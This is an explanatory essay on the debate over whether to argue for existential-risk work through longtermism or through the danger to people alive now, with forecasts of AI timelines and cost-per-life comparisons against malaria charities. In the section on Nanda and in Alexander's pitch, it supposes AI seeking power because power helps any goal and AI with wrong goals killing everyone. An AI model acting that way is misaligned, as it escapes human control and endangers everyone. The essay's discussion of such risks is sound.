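# Longtermism or plain existential risk: the debate over how to make the case

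## What longtermism and existential risk mean, and how the dispute began

Longtermism is the view that looking after the people who will live in the future is one of the most important moral tasks we face today. Its best-known advocate is Will MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good and then act on it. Many members work to prevent catastrophes that could end human history, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They have often used longtermism to explain this work to newcomers, arguing that an enormous number of people may live after us, and that a catastrophe that ended humanity would prevent them from ever existing.

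Between 2021 and 2023, several writers in and around the movement proposed a simpler argument. They said the same catastrophes might soon kill everyone now alive, and that nobody needs philosophy to see that this is bad. Others replied that the danger to living people justifies less than these writers thought, and that some valuable work makes sense only if future people count. The two sides disagreed partly because they used some words differently.

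### Longtermism and strong longtermism

The blogger Scott Alexander quoted a definition of longtermism by MacAskill in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), one of the posts that set off the dispute. MacAskill replied beneath the post that the quotation was from spring 2020 and that he had since separated two claims. Longtermism is the claim that safeguarding the interests of future generations should be *a* key moral priority today, and strong longtermism is the claim that it should be *the* key moral priority. So a longtermist can split her donations between a malaria charity and a fund for preventing pandemics, while a strong longtermist would need some special reason to give anything to the malaria charity.

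MacAskill defends only the weaker claim in his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He is more confident of it and thinks the difference between the two claims has little practical effect for now. In an interview about the book with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, he guessed that society spends perhaps 0.1 per cent of its resources on safeguarding future generations. He said he would be very happy with 1 per cent, and that whether the right figure is 10 per cent or more can wait.

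MacAskill's case has three premises: future people matter morally, there could be enormous numbers of them, and people now alive can make a difference to their lives. To support the first, he imagines a hiker who drops broken glass on a trail, knowing that somebody will cut themselves on it in a hundred years. He thinks the fact that the victim may not exist yet is no reason to leave it there. The second premise depends on how long humanity lasts. If humans last as long as a typical mammal species, about 1,000 people will live for every person alive today. If they last until the Earth is no longer habitable, or settle other stars, there will be millions or more for every person alive today.

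Ratios of that size also explain why the strong view makes people uneasy. In Slow Boring's *What's long-term about “longtermism”?*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias imagined a 0.001 per cent chance that climate change will cause human extinction, which someone could cut to 0.0001 per cent by killing half of humanity. If only living people count, the killing is absurd, since it would save about 72,000 lives in expectation and end four billion. With 1,000 future people for each living one, the expected gain rises to about 72 million lives, which is still far too few. Somewhere above 55,000 to one, however, the expected gain exceeds the four billion deaths. A strong longtermist can still reject the killing by holding that mass murder is wrong whatever the total, and Yglesias remarks that the longtermists who worry about AI do not reason from cases like this one.

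### Existential, extinction and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney describe the second kind as another irreversible outcome "similarly bad to extinction".

Extinction risk is the narrower risk that every human dies, for example from an engineered virus. Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety, points out in *Simplify EA pitches to “holy shit, x-risk”* (2022) that such a disaster would have to reach even farmers in Australia, the crews of nuclear submarines, people in bunkers and people in space.

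Humanity could also lose its potential while everybody survives. One way is value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes entrenched for a very long time. If a government used obedient AI to make its ideology permanent, that would be an existential catastrophe, even if nobody died. MacAskill thinks a large share of the future's expected value could be lost this way, with engineers learning to control AI and people then using it to lock in poor values. Some writers treat s-risk, the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, as a separate category. One reader of Alexander's post explained that this worry covers both the loss of a good future and the suffering that would replace it.

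A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or damage on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A nuclear war that killed half the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors managed to rebuild.

The difference between global catastrophe and extinction matters more to someone who counts future people as well as the living. Yglesias retells an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a nuclear war that kills 99.9 per cent of humanity with one that kills everybody. Most people consider the two about equally bad. Parfit thought the second far worse, because survivors of the first could repopulate the Earth and have descendants for thousands of years. (Yglesias puts the survivors at 70 million, which fits a war that kills 99 per cent; killing 99.9 per cent of eight billion people would leave eight million. The argument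 needs only enough survivors to repopulate.) For someone who counts only the living, the difference almost disappears. One commenter on Alexander's post noted that on such a view, going from 80 to 81 per cent of the population killed is as bad as going from 99 to 100, because each step kills 80 million people.

### Whether never existing is a loss

MacAskill acknowledged in his interview with 80,000 Hours that preventing extinction differs from picking up the glass in an awkward way. People who prevent extinction do not benefit future people in the ordinary way, but make it possible for them to exist at all. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so never coming into existence is no loss. A couple who decide against having a child harm nobody on this view, however happy the child would have been.

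MacAskill finds the person-affecting view intuitive but thinks it is mistaken. It would clearly be wrong to create a person who would live for ten years in extreme suffering, because of the harm to that person. He argues that if the misery of a life counts against creating it, the happiness of a life should count in favour. A defender of the view can reject this symmetry, because the suffering child would exist to be harmed, whereas if a happy person is never created, nobody misses out on the happiness. MacAskill calls population ethics, which deals with such questions, one of the hardest areas of moral philosophy.

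The person-affecting view is often held together with the present-lives view, the assumption that only people alive now count, but the two are different. Suppose someone steps on the hiker's glass in a hundred years, and that person will exist whatever the hiker does. The hiker's carelessness is then worse for someone, so a holder of the person-affecting view can object to it, while a holder of the present-lives view cannot, because the person is not alive now. On both views, the loss of the generations that extinction would prevent adds nothing to its badness.

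### Two meanings of "long-term"

The word "longtermism" brings to mind plans for centuries from now. Eli Lifland defended the appeal to future people in August 2022 but thought the word misleading, because it blurs the difference between trying to influence events far in the future and trying to influence events in the next few decades for the sake of their long-term effects. An example of the first is investing money for a charity to spend in three centuries, and an example of the second is paying for a stockpile of protective masks because a pandemic in the 2030s might end humanity's future.

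Much of the scepticism about longtermism concerns distant events. Nobody can foresee what a gift made today will do in three hundred years, which is a serious objection to the investment fund. The objection is much weaker against the masks, which need to work only once and soon, but it still has some force. A commenter on Alexander's post argued that the longtermist case needs existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. If a civilisation escapes one disaster only to die in the next, it does not gain the vast future that made its rescue look so valuable.

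In practice, the movement's donors were mostly paying for work on near-term risks. Alexander estimated that the average biosecurity project paid for by the movement's long-term funds aimed to prevent pandemics in the next 10 to 30 years. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts of AI progress many in the movement relied on, had predicted transformative AI around 2050 and by 2022 had moved her median date to 2040, according to Yglesias.

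Replacing "longtermism" with "existential risk" still leaves a reference to the distant future, because existential risk is defined as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. One participant in the forum debate raised this point against Alexander's framing. The threat itself may be ten years away, and a longtermist has every reason to care about a threat that close. The commenter suggested that anyone who wants to warn listeners that AI may kill them should avoid both terms and speak of an imminent risk of human extinction. Greaves and Tarsney likewise begin what they call the standard argument for longtermism with two claims about the present, that risks from technology are worryingly high and that society could significantly reduce them.

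The important difference is therefore in people's reasons, and has little to do with dates. A longtermist and a father who fears for his daughter may support the same inspection of the same AI laboratory in the same year. They disagree about how much the inspection is worth and what else would serve their purpose equally well.

### What people believe who are not longtermists

People who decline the longtermist label may hold any of several views, which have different consequences. The strictest is the present-lives view, which counts only people who already exist. Few people would accept it as the whole of morality, but it makes a good test. If a project looks worthwhile on this view, the case for it does not depend on future generations.

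A more common position gives weight to the next few generations. According to one passage in the discussion headed *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism*, and contrary to that title, most of the projects longtermists pursue require concern only for grandchildren or perhaps great-grandchildren, and the rest require concern for the next thousand years or so. Nanda holds a version of this position in which people alive now matter somewhat more than people of the near future and significantly more than those of the distant future. He does not really identify as a longtermist.

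Such views count far fewer future lives than MacAskill's does. If the population stays at eight billion and people live for 80 years, about 10 billion people will be born over the next century and about 100 billion over the next thousand years. Compared with counting only people alive now, counting the next century roughly doubles the number of lives at stake in extinction. Counting the next millennium multiplies it by about thirteen, and MacAskill's low estimate multiplies it by a thousand.

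Some people care about the future out of ordinary concern for descendants, without any calculation. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, said that costly scientific research and buildings made to last would feel much less worthwhile to him if humanity were going to disappear in 2040 or 2070. MacAskill replied with a proverb about old men who plant trees whose shade they will never sit in. People who feel this way will readily agree that extinction would be worse than the deaths alone, but they have no figure for how much worse, so they can't quickly tell a donor whether to fund mosquito nets or AI safety research.

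Members of the movement use the word neartermist for someone who judges actions by their effects on people or animals living now or soon. The word covers people who hold the present-lives view and many who care about the next generation or two, which is one reason arguments against "neartermists" often don't apply to some of the people they are aimed at.

### How the dispute began

Claire Zabel (2023), a grant-maker at the foundation Open Philanthropy, recalls in *EA and Longtermism* that many people now working on existential risks, herself included, first took up the general principles of effective altruism, then met arguments about the importance of the far future, and through those came to AI and engineered pandemics. She thinks the philosophy was more likely to be decisive a decade earlier, because existential risks then seemed less likely to arise soon or at all. By 2022 AI systems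 had visibly improved, a larger number of well-regarded people were voicing alarm about them, and respected institutions had coped with COVID-19 worse than many had expected.

Yet just as the danger began to look near, the movement was branding itself as "long-term". Alexander's post listed three examples: the Long-Term Future Fund; the new FTX Future Fund, which drew on Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune and advertised its support for projects to improve "humanity's long-term prospects"; and *What We Owe the Future*, a book still some months from publication that would present longtermism to a mass readership.

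The argument for doing without longtermism was older than the quarrel about names. In October 2021 Carl Shulman, a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made it using ordinary cost-benefit analysis in the podcast episode *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (2021). In his post of 11 February 2022, Nanda advised leaving moral philosophy out of introductions to the movement. Alexander made much the same case in April; when a reader pointed out the resemblance, he replied that he had read Nanda's post without noticing how similar it was, and apologised. On 4 July a pseudonymous writer published *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, which compared the writer's own chance of dying from AI with the ordinary causes of death. MacAskill's book appeared in August, and he answered Alexander while the first reviews were coming out. On 14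 August Lifland published rough estimates to test whether existential risk would still come first if future people did not count, and concluded that it might not. Yglesias replied to him soon afterwards that the real controversy was over the factual question of how likely AI is to kill everyone within a few decades. In June 2023 Zabel published a memo she had written for a retreat in July 2022, proposing that recruiters for this work talk more about existential risk and less about longtermism and effective altruism.

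## The argument for leading with the danger to people now alive

The reasoning behind Alexander's and Nanda's advice comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI or an engineered pandemic may kill everyone within the listener's own lifetime.
2. A listener will accept only a few strange claims before losing patience.
3. The claim that people of the far future should weigh heavily in our decisions is a strange one.
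4. The danger to living people is reason enough to act, so the case does not need the far future.
5. Anyone recruiting people to work on these risks should therefore leave the far future out of the opening pitch.

The conclusion concerns only what to tell newcomers. Alexander thought that philosophers whose real motive is longtermism should say so.

### Alexander's version and Nanda's

Alexander started from a 2020 forecast by Cotra, who estimated how much computation it might take to train an AI comparable to a human brain, and when somebody would be able to afford it. *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* cites the result as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, by 2031, and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. In words he called deliberately inflammatory, Alexander then wrote that if you are under about 50, AI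 with the wrong goals might kill "you and everyone you know". The usual introduction at the time asked people whether their descendants in the year 30,000 mattered as much as they did.

Alexander also cared about which objections a speaker has to answer. Someone who hears the longtermist pitch may reply that nobody can know how our actions will affect the year 30,000, or that it is heartless to put the unborn ahead of people who are suffering now. The conversation can end before anyone asks whether AI is dangerous. If the speaker opens with the danger, the obvious reply is to doubt it, and Alexander thought that doubt was the one most worth clearing up. He saw little downside to the change, since he believed the two outlooks rarely recommend different projects.

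Nanda was more exact about how large the danger has to be. In *Simplify EA pitches to "holy shit, x-risk"* he argued that most of the movement's practical conclusions would follow if AI had at least a 1 per cent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime and engineered pandemics had at least a 0.1 per cent chance. His own estimate for AI was 10 to 20 per cent, with high uncertainty.

Nanda's case for the AI figure begins with the human brain. Evolution produced general intelligence very inefficiently and under tight constraints, such as a skull that must fit through the birth canal, so engineers can probably do better. Gorillas survive mainly because humans let them, and humans might depend in the same way on a more intelligent successor. An AI that could plan, understood the world and outperformed people at important tasks might also have a reason to seek power, since power helps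 with almost any goal. AI research was less than 70 years old, and Nanda reckoned that a dominant approach lasts 10 to 30 years, so even if current methods failed, another approach would have time to succeed before he died.

Nanda supported the pandemic figure by pointing to COVID-19, which had killed about 15 million people by his count. A virus that spread as easily and killed 30 per cent of those it infected, as smallpox did, would be far worse. Some laboratories were trying to make bird flu pass between humans, and some companies that manufacture DNA to order did not screen out smallpox. He was unsure whether a pathogen could kill everyone, though he thought one that killed 99 per cent of people might lead to extinction. He added that biology was not his field.

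Nanda himself worked full time on AI safety without the philosophy, and had just joined the AI company Anthropic. He was highly sceptical of total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, and vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views. But he said these disagreements with his colleagues had basically no important implications for what he did.

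Nanda listed many caveats, and some of them limit his argument considerably. He called his two claims "really weird beliefs" and thought newcomers were right to be sceptical but should read for a few hours before dismissing them. A person can accept the reasoning and still be unable to spend a career on a disaster that may never come; Nanda said much of his motivation came from intellectual satisfaction and the company of people who shared his concern. He also accepted that someone might agree about the risks and still reasonably put climate change, global poverty or factory farming first. This concession is hard to reconcile with calling the two claims sufficient. They may show that AI safety is important, but a person who already works on something important needs to know how the two compare before changing jobs.

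A critic replied that a 1 per cent risk is a reason to act only if somebody can lower it. Nanda guessed that the movement's combined efforts could cut the risk from AI by about a tenth. The argument also depends on this guess, which a listener may find as hard to believe as the risk itself.

### Yglesias and Karnofsky

Yglesias reached a similar position by asking whether people disagree about values or about facts. He writes in Slow Boring that effective altruism began by challenging people's values. Nobody disputes that Burundi is poorer than Baltimore, or that public health programmes save more lives than aquariums do. People who donate to aquariums know this and give anyway. With AI, the disagreement is about facts. The claim that current research may lead to human extinction within 20 to 40 years is highly controversial, but hardly anybody would deny that we should try to prevent extinction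 if the claim is true.

He illustrates this with a hypothetical malaria researcher who is studying a bed net programme when she discovers a new parasite that is very likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now living. She would need to convince others that the parasite was real, but trying to convince them of the moral outlook that led her to study bed nets would waste her time.

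The parasite in this example is *very likely* to kill everyone, and Yglesias describes the danger from AI in the same way, as a high probability of disaster in the short term. His argument that people of any values will agree is sound for a danger of that size. It is much weaker for a danger of one in a thousand, because people who all want to avoid extinction can disagree about what to give up for so small a reduction in risk.

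Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, says in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good* that he is convinced risks from advanced AI are important mostly because he thinks they are very big and very neglected. He says they would deserve attention even on modest estimates of how many people they affect, but he is less convinced that they would be worth working on if they were very small.

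The rest of the piece is a dialogue between a utilitarian Karnofsky, who counts everyone who might ever exist, and a non-utilitarian one, who doubts that bringing a person into existence benefits them. The utilitarian wins most of the exchanges, but his opponent ends by saying he feels "tricked/talked into seeing no alternative". Karnofsky sympathises with both. If he had a billion dollars to spend and only these arguments to go on, he would put a chunk of it into reducing existential risk, but probably not the majority. He finds the case in his "most important century" essays more compelling, and that case needs no unusual views about population ethics.

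### Whether concern for the future is the harder claim to accept

Karnofsky had thought about these questions for years and still balked, which supports the premise that longtermism is strange. But newcomers usually meet a milder version, that future people matter and there could be a great many of them. One of Nanda's critics recalled that people on introductory courses tended to accept this fairly easily, at least in theory. A commenter on Alexander's post who often talked to new members found it much easier to get them to take the basic ideas of longtermism seriously than to persuade them that they might personally die from AI. MacAskill replied to Alexander that many people hate the idea of AI risk and see it as a tech-industry preoccupation or a doomsday cult. He argued that because most people working on existential risk think the bulk of it comes from AI, a pitch about existential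 risk is mainly a pitch about AI.

Nanda's critic also pointed out that Nanda's minimal argument about AI runs to more than a page, whereas the argument for longtermism takes a couple of sentences. The comparison is fair, but those sentences establish only that future people count for something. It takes much more to show that future people should determine someone's choice of career. Nanda conceded the mild claim but doubted that people accept the strong one. He had run introductory courses too, and in his experience many participants found longtermism weird, and some who later called themselves longtermists were deferring to the people around them. One person who had just finished such a course wrote to thank him. The weeks on longtermism had left that reader wondering whether they belonged in the movement.

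These impressions conflict less than they seem to. The commenter who often talked to new members noticed that reactions sometimes reverse as people learn more, because longtermism leads to strange conclusions on reflection, while the danger from AI becomes more alarming once people see what experts think. So people may readily agree with longtermism at first but find it harder to act on later. All of this evidence is anecdotal and comes from people who had chosen to attend ethics courses. MacAskill pointed to message tests in which the two themes did about equally well with a broader public.

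Nanda argued that each extra claim gives a speaker another chance to lose an audience with limited patience. Nobody will work on AI safety without believing that AI is dangerous, so starting with longtermism seems only to add another claim the audience must accept. This assumes that accepting longtermism doesn't make people more receptive to the claim about AI. Nanda's critic rejected that assumption, because someone who has come to care about the distant future has a strong reason to look into the risks of extinction and will listen for longer.

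Suppose, for illustration, that 20 per cent of an audience would accept the claim about AI if they heard it first, and 50 per cent would accept longtermism. Starting with longtermism would then recruit more people only if over 40 per cent of those who accepted it went on to accept the claim about AI. Nobody in the exchange had real figures. Nanda granted that longtermists think harder about extinction, but he believed that people judge a moral claim partly by what accepting it would require of them, so the danger should come first. By the end, he and his critic more or less agreed that courses should cover existential risk before longtermism and make clear that nobody needs to accept longtermism to work on existential risk.

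### How the size of the risk changes the argument for a listener aged 30

The two pitches also depend on different beliefs about the risk from AI. A listener who cares about the far future can have reason to act even if the risk is very small, while one who does not has to believe it is fairly large. An advocate who leaves out longtermism therefore has a harder factual claim to establish.

A woman of 30 who would otherwise live to 80 would lose 30 years of life if a catastrophe killed her at 50. The table gives her average loss at three levels of risk. It also gives the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now alive, and the expected loss if a thousand future people would have lived for each of them, which is MacAskill's low estimate.

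| Chance that everyone dies | Her average loss | Expected deaths among the living | Expected loss including future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3 years | 800 million | about 800 billion lives |
| 1 per cent | 3.6 months | 80 million | about 80 billion lives |
| 0.1 per cent | 11 days | 8 million | about 8 billion lives |

If the risk of near-term extinction is 10 per cent, someone with thirty years left to live loses three years on average. That is a large loss, and everyone she knows faces a similar one, so she hardly needs persuading. At 0.1 per cent she loses eleven days on average, and few people would change careers over that. At the same 0.1 per cent, a longtermist counts an expected loss as large as the certain death of everyone alive today. That figure assumes that humanity will have a long future if it survives, but even a hundredth of it is ten times the expected loss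 among people now alive.

Karnofsky's utilitarian takes this much further. He compares preventing 10,000 early deaths today with lowering the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. Allowing only a 1 per cent chance that humanity lasts long enough to number a billion billion people, he values the lower risk at 100 million lives. If only people now alive count, the same reduction is worth 80 lives, and preventing the 10,000 deaths does far more good.

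A commenter on Alexander's post who taught an introductory course asked students to convert the risk into deaths a year. A 10 per cent chance of extinction over the next century comes to about 7 million deaths a year, roughly 17 times as many as malaria causes. A 1 per cent chance comes to 700,000, which in the commenter's view made AI as important as malaria and much more neglected. A 0.1 per cent chance comes to 70,000, and the commenter would spend less on a risk that small than on likelier problems. By this measure, the plain pitch stops being clearly strong at about Nanda's minimum for AI, and his minimum for pandemics is below that point. Nanda more or less accepted this, writing that if someone rejects his two claims, the moral arguments he wanted to leave out may become much more important.

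The middle row causes the most trouble in conversation. Another commenter, who put the risk from AI at perhaps 1 per cent, recalled how little many people had cared about a similar chance of dying from COVID-19. People tend to treat small percentages as zero. The commenter found that explaining to such a person why 1 per cent matters can sound a lot like explaining longtermism.

Dates also matter if the listener gives less weight to harms further in the future. A third commenter mentioned a discount rate of 5 per cent a year. At that rate, a death ten years from now counts for about 61 per cent of a death today, and one thirty years from now for about 23 per cent. For a longtermist who applies no such discount, it matters little whether dangerous AI arrives in 2035 or 2055, but the plain existential risk pitch is weaker for the later date.

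### What forecasters expected in 2026

In February 2026, Alexander revisited Cotra's forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and concluded that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible. He wrote that most discussion now ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates came mainly from people who expected the current approach to AI to fail.

Most of the forecast's error came from its estimate of how quickly training methods would improve. Cotra expected better methods to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the true figure was nearer 200 per cent. She had relied mainly on a single study of image recognition and said openly that she had spent the least time on this part. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, the model projected that the effective computing power behind the leading systems would grow 3.6-fold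 a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the projected rate gives growth of about 600-fold and the actual rate about 140,000-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

Other forecasters had moved the same way. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward two of its three authors' median dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo's date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. Cotra published predictions for 2026 in January, and within weeks wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering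 predictions already looked much too conservative.

Opinion on AI timelines has also been volatile. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy thought it would take another decade to make AI agents work, and that two months later he was comparing their effect on his profession to an earthquake. Wiblin was finishing a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened when opinion reversed. He is impressed by the new evidence but sees gaps in it. The best systems often complete software tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, but these tasks are clearly specified, which is the kind AI does best. At the level of difficulty where a system succeeds half the time, it fails every attempt at about a third of the tasks. He still thinks long timelines are possible.

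The new dates matter less to the woman of 30 than to older people. If she was 30 in 2022, Cotra's original forecast already gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI before she turned 60. If she thought such an AI had a one in fifty chance of killing everyone, her risk by then already reached Nanda's 1 per cent. Even if its arrival before 2052 became certain, her risk would at most double, unless faster progress also made AI more dangerous by leaving less time for safety work. Someone who was 70 in 2022 had, on the original figures, a 10 per cent chance of seeing transformative AI by the age of 79. If 2030 is now the middle estimate, that chance is at least five times as high, and Alexander's age limit of about 50 is out of date.

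MacAskill warned in 2022 that if AI progress slowed considerably over ten years, people recruited by the plain existential risk pitch would drift away and those who had promoted it would look foolish. Four years later, progress had instead outrun the forecast Alexander relied on, which strengthened the premise that dangerous AI may arrive within the listener's lifetime.

But forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive don't measure how likely it is to kill everyone, and estimates of that likelihood differ far more than the dates do. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 0.5 per cent chance that humanity would irrecoverably lose control of AI during 2026. That is half of Nanda's minimum for a whole lifetime, although losing control would not necessarily mean that everyone dies. Others would put the chance over a whole century below 0.5 per cent. One commenter who replied to Alexander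 considered the usual arguments for a high figure brittle, and thought it easy to construct equally brittle arguments for a low one. Their own estimate came from a feeling built up over years of work on the problem, so they could offer a newcomer little except testimony.

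## What a donor's money buys if only people now alive count

A large risk gives people reason to worry, but a donor also needs to know how much safety her money can buy. She could give the same money to a malaria charity, whose results researchers have measured. On the present-lives view, the comparison needs one formula:

cost per life saved = money spent ÷ (people now alive × absolute fall in the probability of extinction)

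The estimate has to use the absolute fall in risk. If a project removes 1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk, the risk drops to 9.9 per cent. That is a fall of a tenth of a percentage point, or one in a thousand, which among eight billion people means eight million lives in expectation. Mistaking "1 per cent of the risk" for "one percentage point" would overstate the result tenfold.

### Alexander's one-in-a-million case

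In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander briefly considered what it would be worth to cut the chance of an apocalypse by one in a million. With about seven billion people alive, that would save 7,000 lives on average, and saving 7,000 lives through the charities GiveWell recommends costs about $30 million. So a donor who counts only the living should choose GiveWell's charities whenever the reduction in risk costs more than $30 million, while a longtermist would pay far more. Alexander doubted that this case would come up in practice. He wrote that nobody can reliably calculate chances so small, and that $30 million would probably buy a much larger reduction.

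Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, questioned both reasons. Paying $30 million for a one-in-a-million cut in existential risk is the same rate as paying $3 billion for a cut of 0.01 per cent. A forum member called Linch had suggested a "0.01% Fund", which would try to cut existential risk by 0.01 per cent for every $100 million to $1 billion spent. Alexander's price is only three times the top of that range, which is well within the error of any such estimate. Small probabilities are also hard to avoid. One day's work by an average AI safety researcher must change the risk by less than one in a million, and somebody still has to decide whether to pay for it.

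### Lifland's 2022 table

Lifland then estimated the cost-effectiveness of several causes, counting only the lives of people now alive. He took his risk estimates from Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*. Ord puts the existential risk this century at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics. Lifland assumed that an existential catastrophe would kill everyone.

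| Cause | Money | Assumed effect | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $100 million a year for 30 years | removes 1 per cent of a 10 per cent risk | 8 million | $375 |
| Engineered pandemics | $250 billion | removes 1 per cent of a 3 per cent risk | 2.4 million | $104,167, lowered to $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $25 billion | removes 1 per cent of a 40 per cent risk of a war that kills 5 billion | 20 million | $1,250 |
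| Any existential risk | $100 million to $1 billion | cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points | 800,000 | $125 to $1,250 |
| Animal welfare | | ten times as effective as GiveWell's charities | | $450 for the equivalent of a human life |
| Global health | | GiveWell's estimate, for example for bed nets | | $4,500 |

The AI figure comes from an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year could reduce the risk by 1 per cent. Lifland had to guess how many years the spending would last and whether the 1 per cent was relative or absolute. He assumed 30 years and a relative reduction. If the reduction were absolute, the cost would be $37.50 per life.

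For pandemics, Lifland started from a paper that put the cost of removing 1 per cent of the risk at $250 billion. That implies $104,167 per life, 23 times the cost for GiveWell's charities. The paper called its estimate conservative, so he supposed that a more optimistic one would be 10 to 100 times cheaper. He used the factor of 100 because the same work would also prevent pandemics too small to threaten extinction, which are much more likely. Pandemics therefore rank ahead of bed nets only because Lifland used his judgement to divide the cost by 100.

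He found no estimate of what it costs to make nuclear war less likely. He assumed that $25 billion would remove 1 per cent of the risk and described this as the same tractability as for pandemics. But the $1,000 he used for pandemics implies a cost of only $2.4 billion for 1 per cent of the risk. At that price, preventing nuclear war would cost $120 per life, the best buy in the table after AI on the absolute reading. An error in the other direction may cancel this one out. Lifland chose the 40 per cent from a range of 10 to 85 per cent for any nuclear war within a century, but the five billion deaths are an average for full-scale war. If only one nuclear war in ten grew to full scale, the cost would rise back to about $1,200 per life.

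Lifland concluded that the options are about equally cost-effective, meaning that they are within a factor of 10 or 100 of each other and that the estimates are too fragile to separate them. Read literally, the table favours the people he was arguing against, since it puts the cost of saving a life through AI safety at a twelfth of the cost through GiveWell's charities. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy, remarked that being "merely" 4 to 20 times better is hardly a slam dunk.

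### How the corrections move the figures

Readers of Lifland's post found several problems with the table. Some raise the cost of preventing extinction and some lower it, and the effect varies by cause.

**People alive now will age and die.** One commenter pointed out that Lifland counts all eight billion people even if the catastrophe comes in 2090, when most of them will be dead and the rest old. Suppose, for simplicity, that ages are spread evenly from 0 to 75 and everyone dies at 75. A catastrophe today would take an average of 37.5 years of life from each person. In 50 years, a third of today's people would still be alive, with 12.5 years left on average, so the total loss would be a ninth as large. If the risk is spread evenly over the century, the expected loss in years of life is a quarter of what Lifland's method implies. If it is spread over only the next 20 years, the expected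 loss is about three-quarters of what his method implies.

Most people who die of malaria are young children, who lose more years of life than the average victim of extinction would. If a child saved by a bed net lives another 60 years, GiveWell's $4,500 per life comes to $75 per year of life. Pandemic prevention at $1,000 per life comes to about $107 per year if the risk is spread over the century, so on these assumptions it costs more per year of life than bed nets. AI safety at $375 per life comes to about $40 per year on the same assumption, and about $13 if the danger lies within 20 years. The shorter forecasts of 2026 therefore strengthen the donor's case for AI safety more than the case for pandemic prevention.

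Another commenter applied the same reasoning to animals. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, and a campaign against cages helps hens that have yet to hatch, since farmers do not move the current flock. Some campaigns aim to have fewer animals born. On a strict present-lives view none of this counts, and the one cause that came close to AI in Lifland's table drops out. The commenter guessed that few people would really accept so strict a view. If future animals do count, the figure of $450 may be far too high. It was calculated by weighting a chicken's experience by its number of neurons, which one reader considered close to the most pessimistic plausible method. Another reader gave a chicken twice the moral weight of a human and estimated that corporate campaigns for chickens were 10,000 times as effective as GiveWell's fund.

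**The 0.01% Fund's range of $100 million to $1 billion is a spending threshold.** It began as an answer to how much the movement should be willing to pay for a 0.01 per cent cut in existential risk. A critic compared this to proposing that GiveWell support any charity that can save a life for $500, which would not show that such charities exist. The threshold also came from people who value future generations, so it is a poor guide to what someone who counts only people now alive can buy.

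Linch replied that the numbers could still be right. Donors to global health had picked their charities from the few with strong evidence, while donors to existential risk had deliberately set aside their dislike of uncertainty and strangeness, so it would not be surprising if the second group had found cheaper ways to save lives. But he said that his own figures came from about an afternoon of clear thinking and some later adjustment. He also accepted a moderate penalty because part of his estimate rested on measures such as refuges, which help humanity to recover but do not stop most people from dying. The same doubt applies to *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, which takes the median of several such thresholds. That median, about $580 per present life, also reflects what people would be willing to pay, so correcting Lifland's table would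 mean deleting the row.

The objection that matters most to a donor is that returns diminish. A commenter called Ben, who had covered the subject in an 80,000 Hours newsletter, made this case most fully. He guessed that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk does a great deal of good. But funders will probably spend tens of billions over the next few decades, and perhaps hundreds. They would pay for the best projects anyway, so a gift today adds one more project at the end of the list, where Ben expected returns to be 10 to 100 times lower. If Lifland's $375 per life describes the early money, the cost at the end of the list is between $3,750 and $37,500 per life. Near the lower figure, AI safety and bed nets save lives at about the same cost, and at the higher one bed nets are much cheaper.

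In his newsletter, Ben considered a cut of one percentage point in existential risk, from Ord's total of 16 per cent to 15. He calculated that this would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's best charities if it cost less than $234 billion. If those charities save a life for $4,500, the limit would be $360 billion. He thought the first point might cost $10 billion, or $125 per life, and the next $100 billion or more, which is at least $1,250 per life. He therefore considered existential risk a contender for the top cause even when he counted only the present generation, though he would not call it the clear winner.

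Lifland was less sure that the early money had been well spent. AI safety researchers did not yet agree on their basic methods, so there may have been no easy gains, and he found it unclear whether past work had done any good on balance, apart from bringing people into the field. Another commenter suggested logarithmic returns, meaning that each tenfold increase in spending buys the same fall in risk. The cost of saving the next life then rises in proportion to total spending. If AI safety saves lives at $375 each today, its cost per life will match that of GiveWell's charities once total spending has grown twelvefold.

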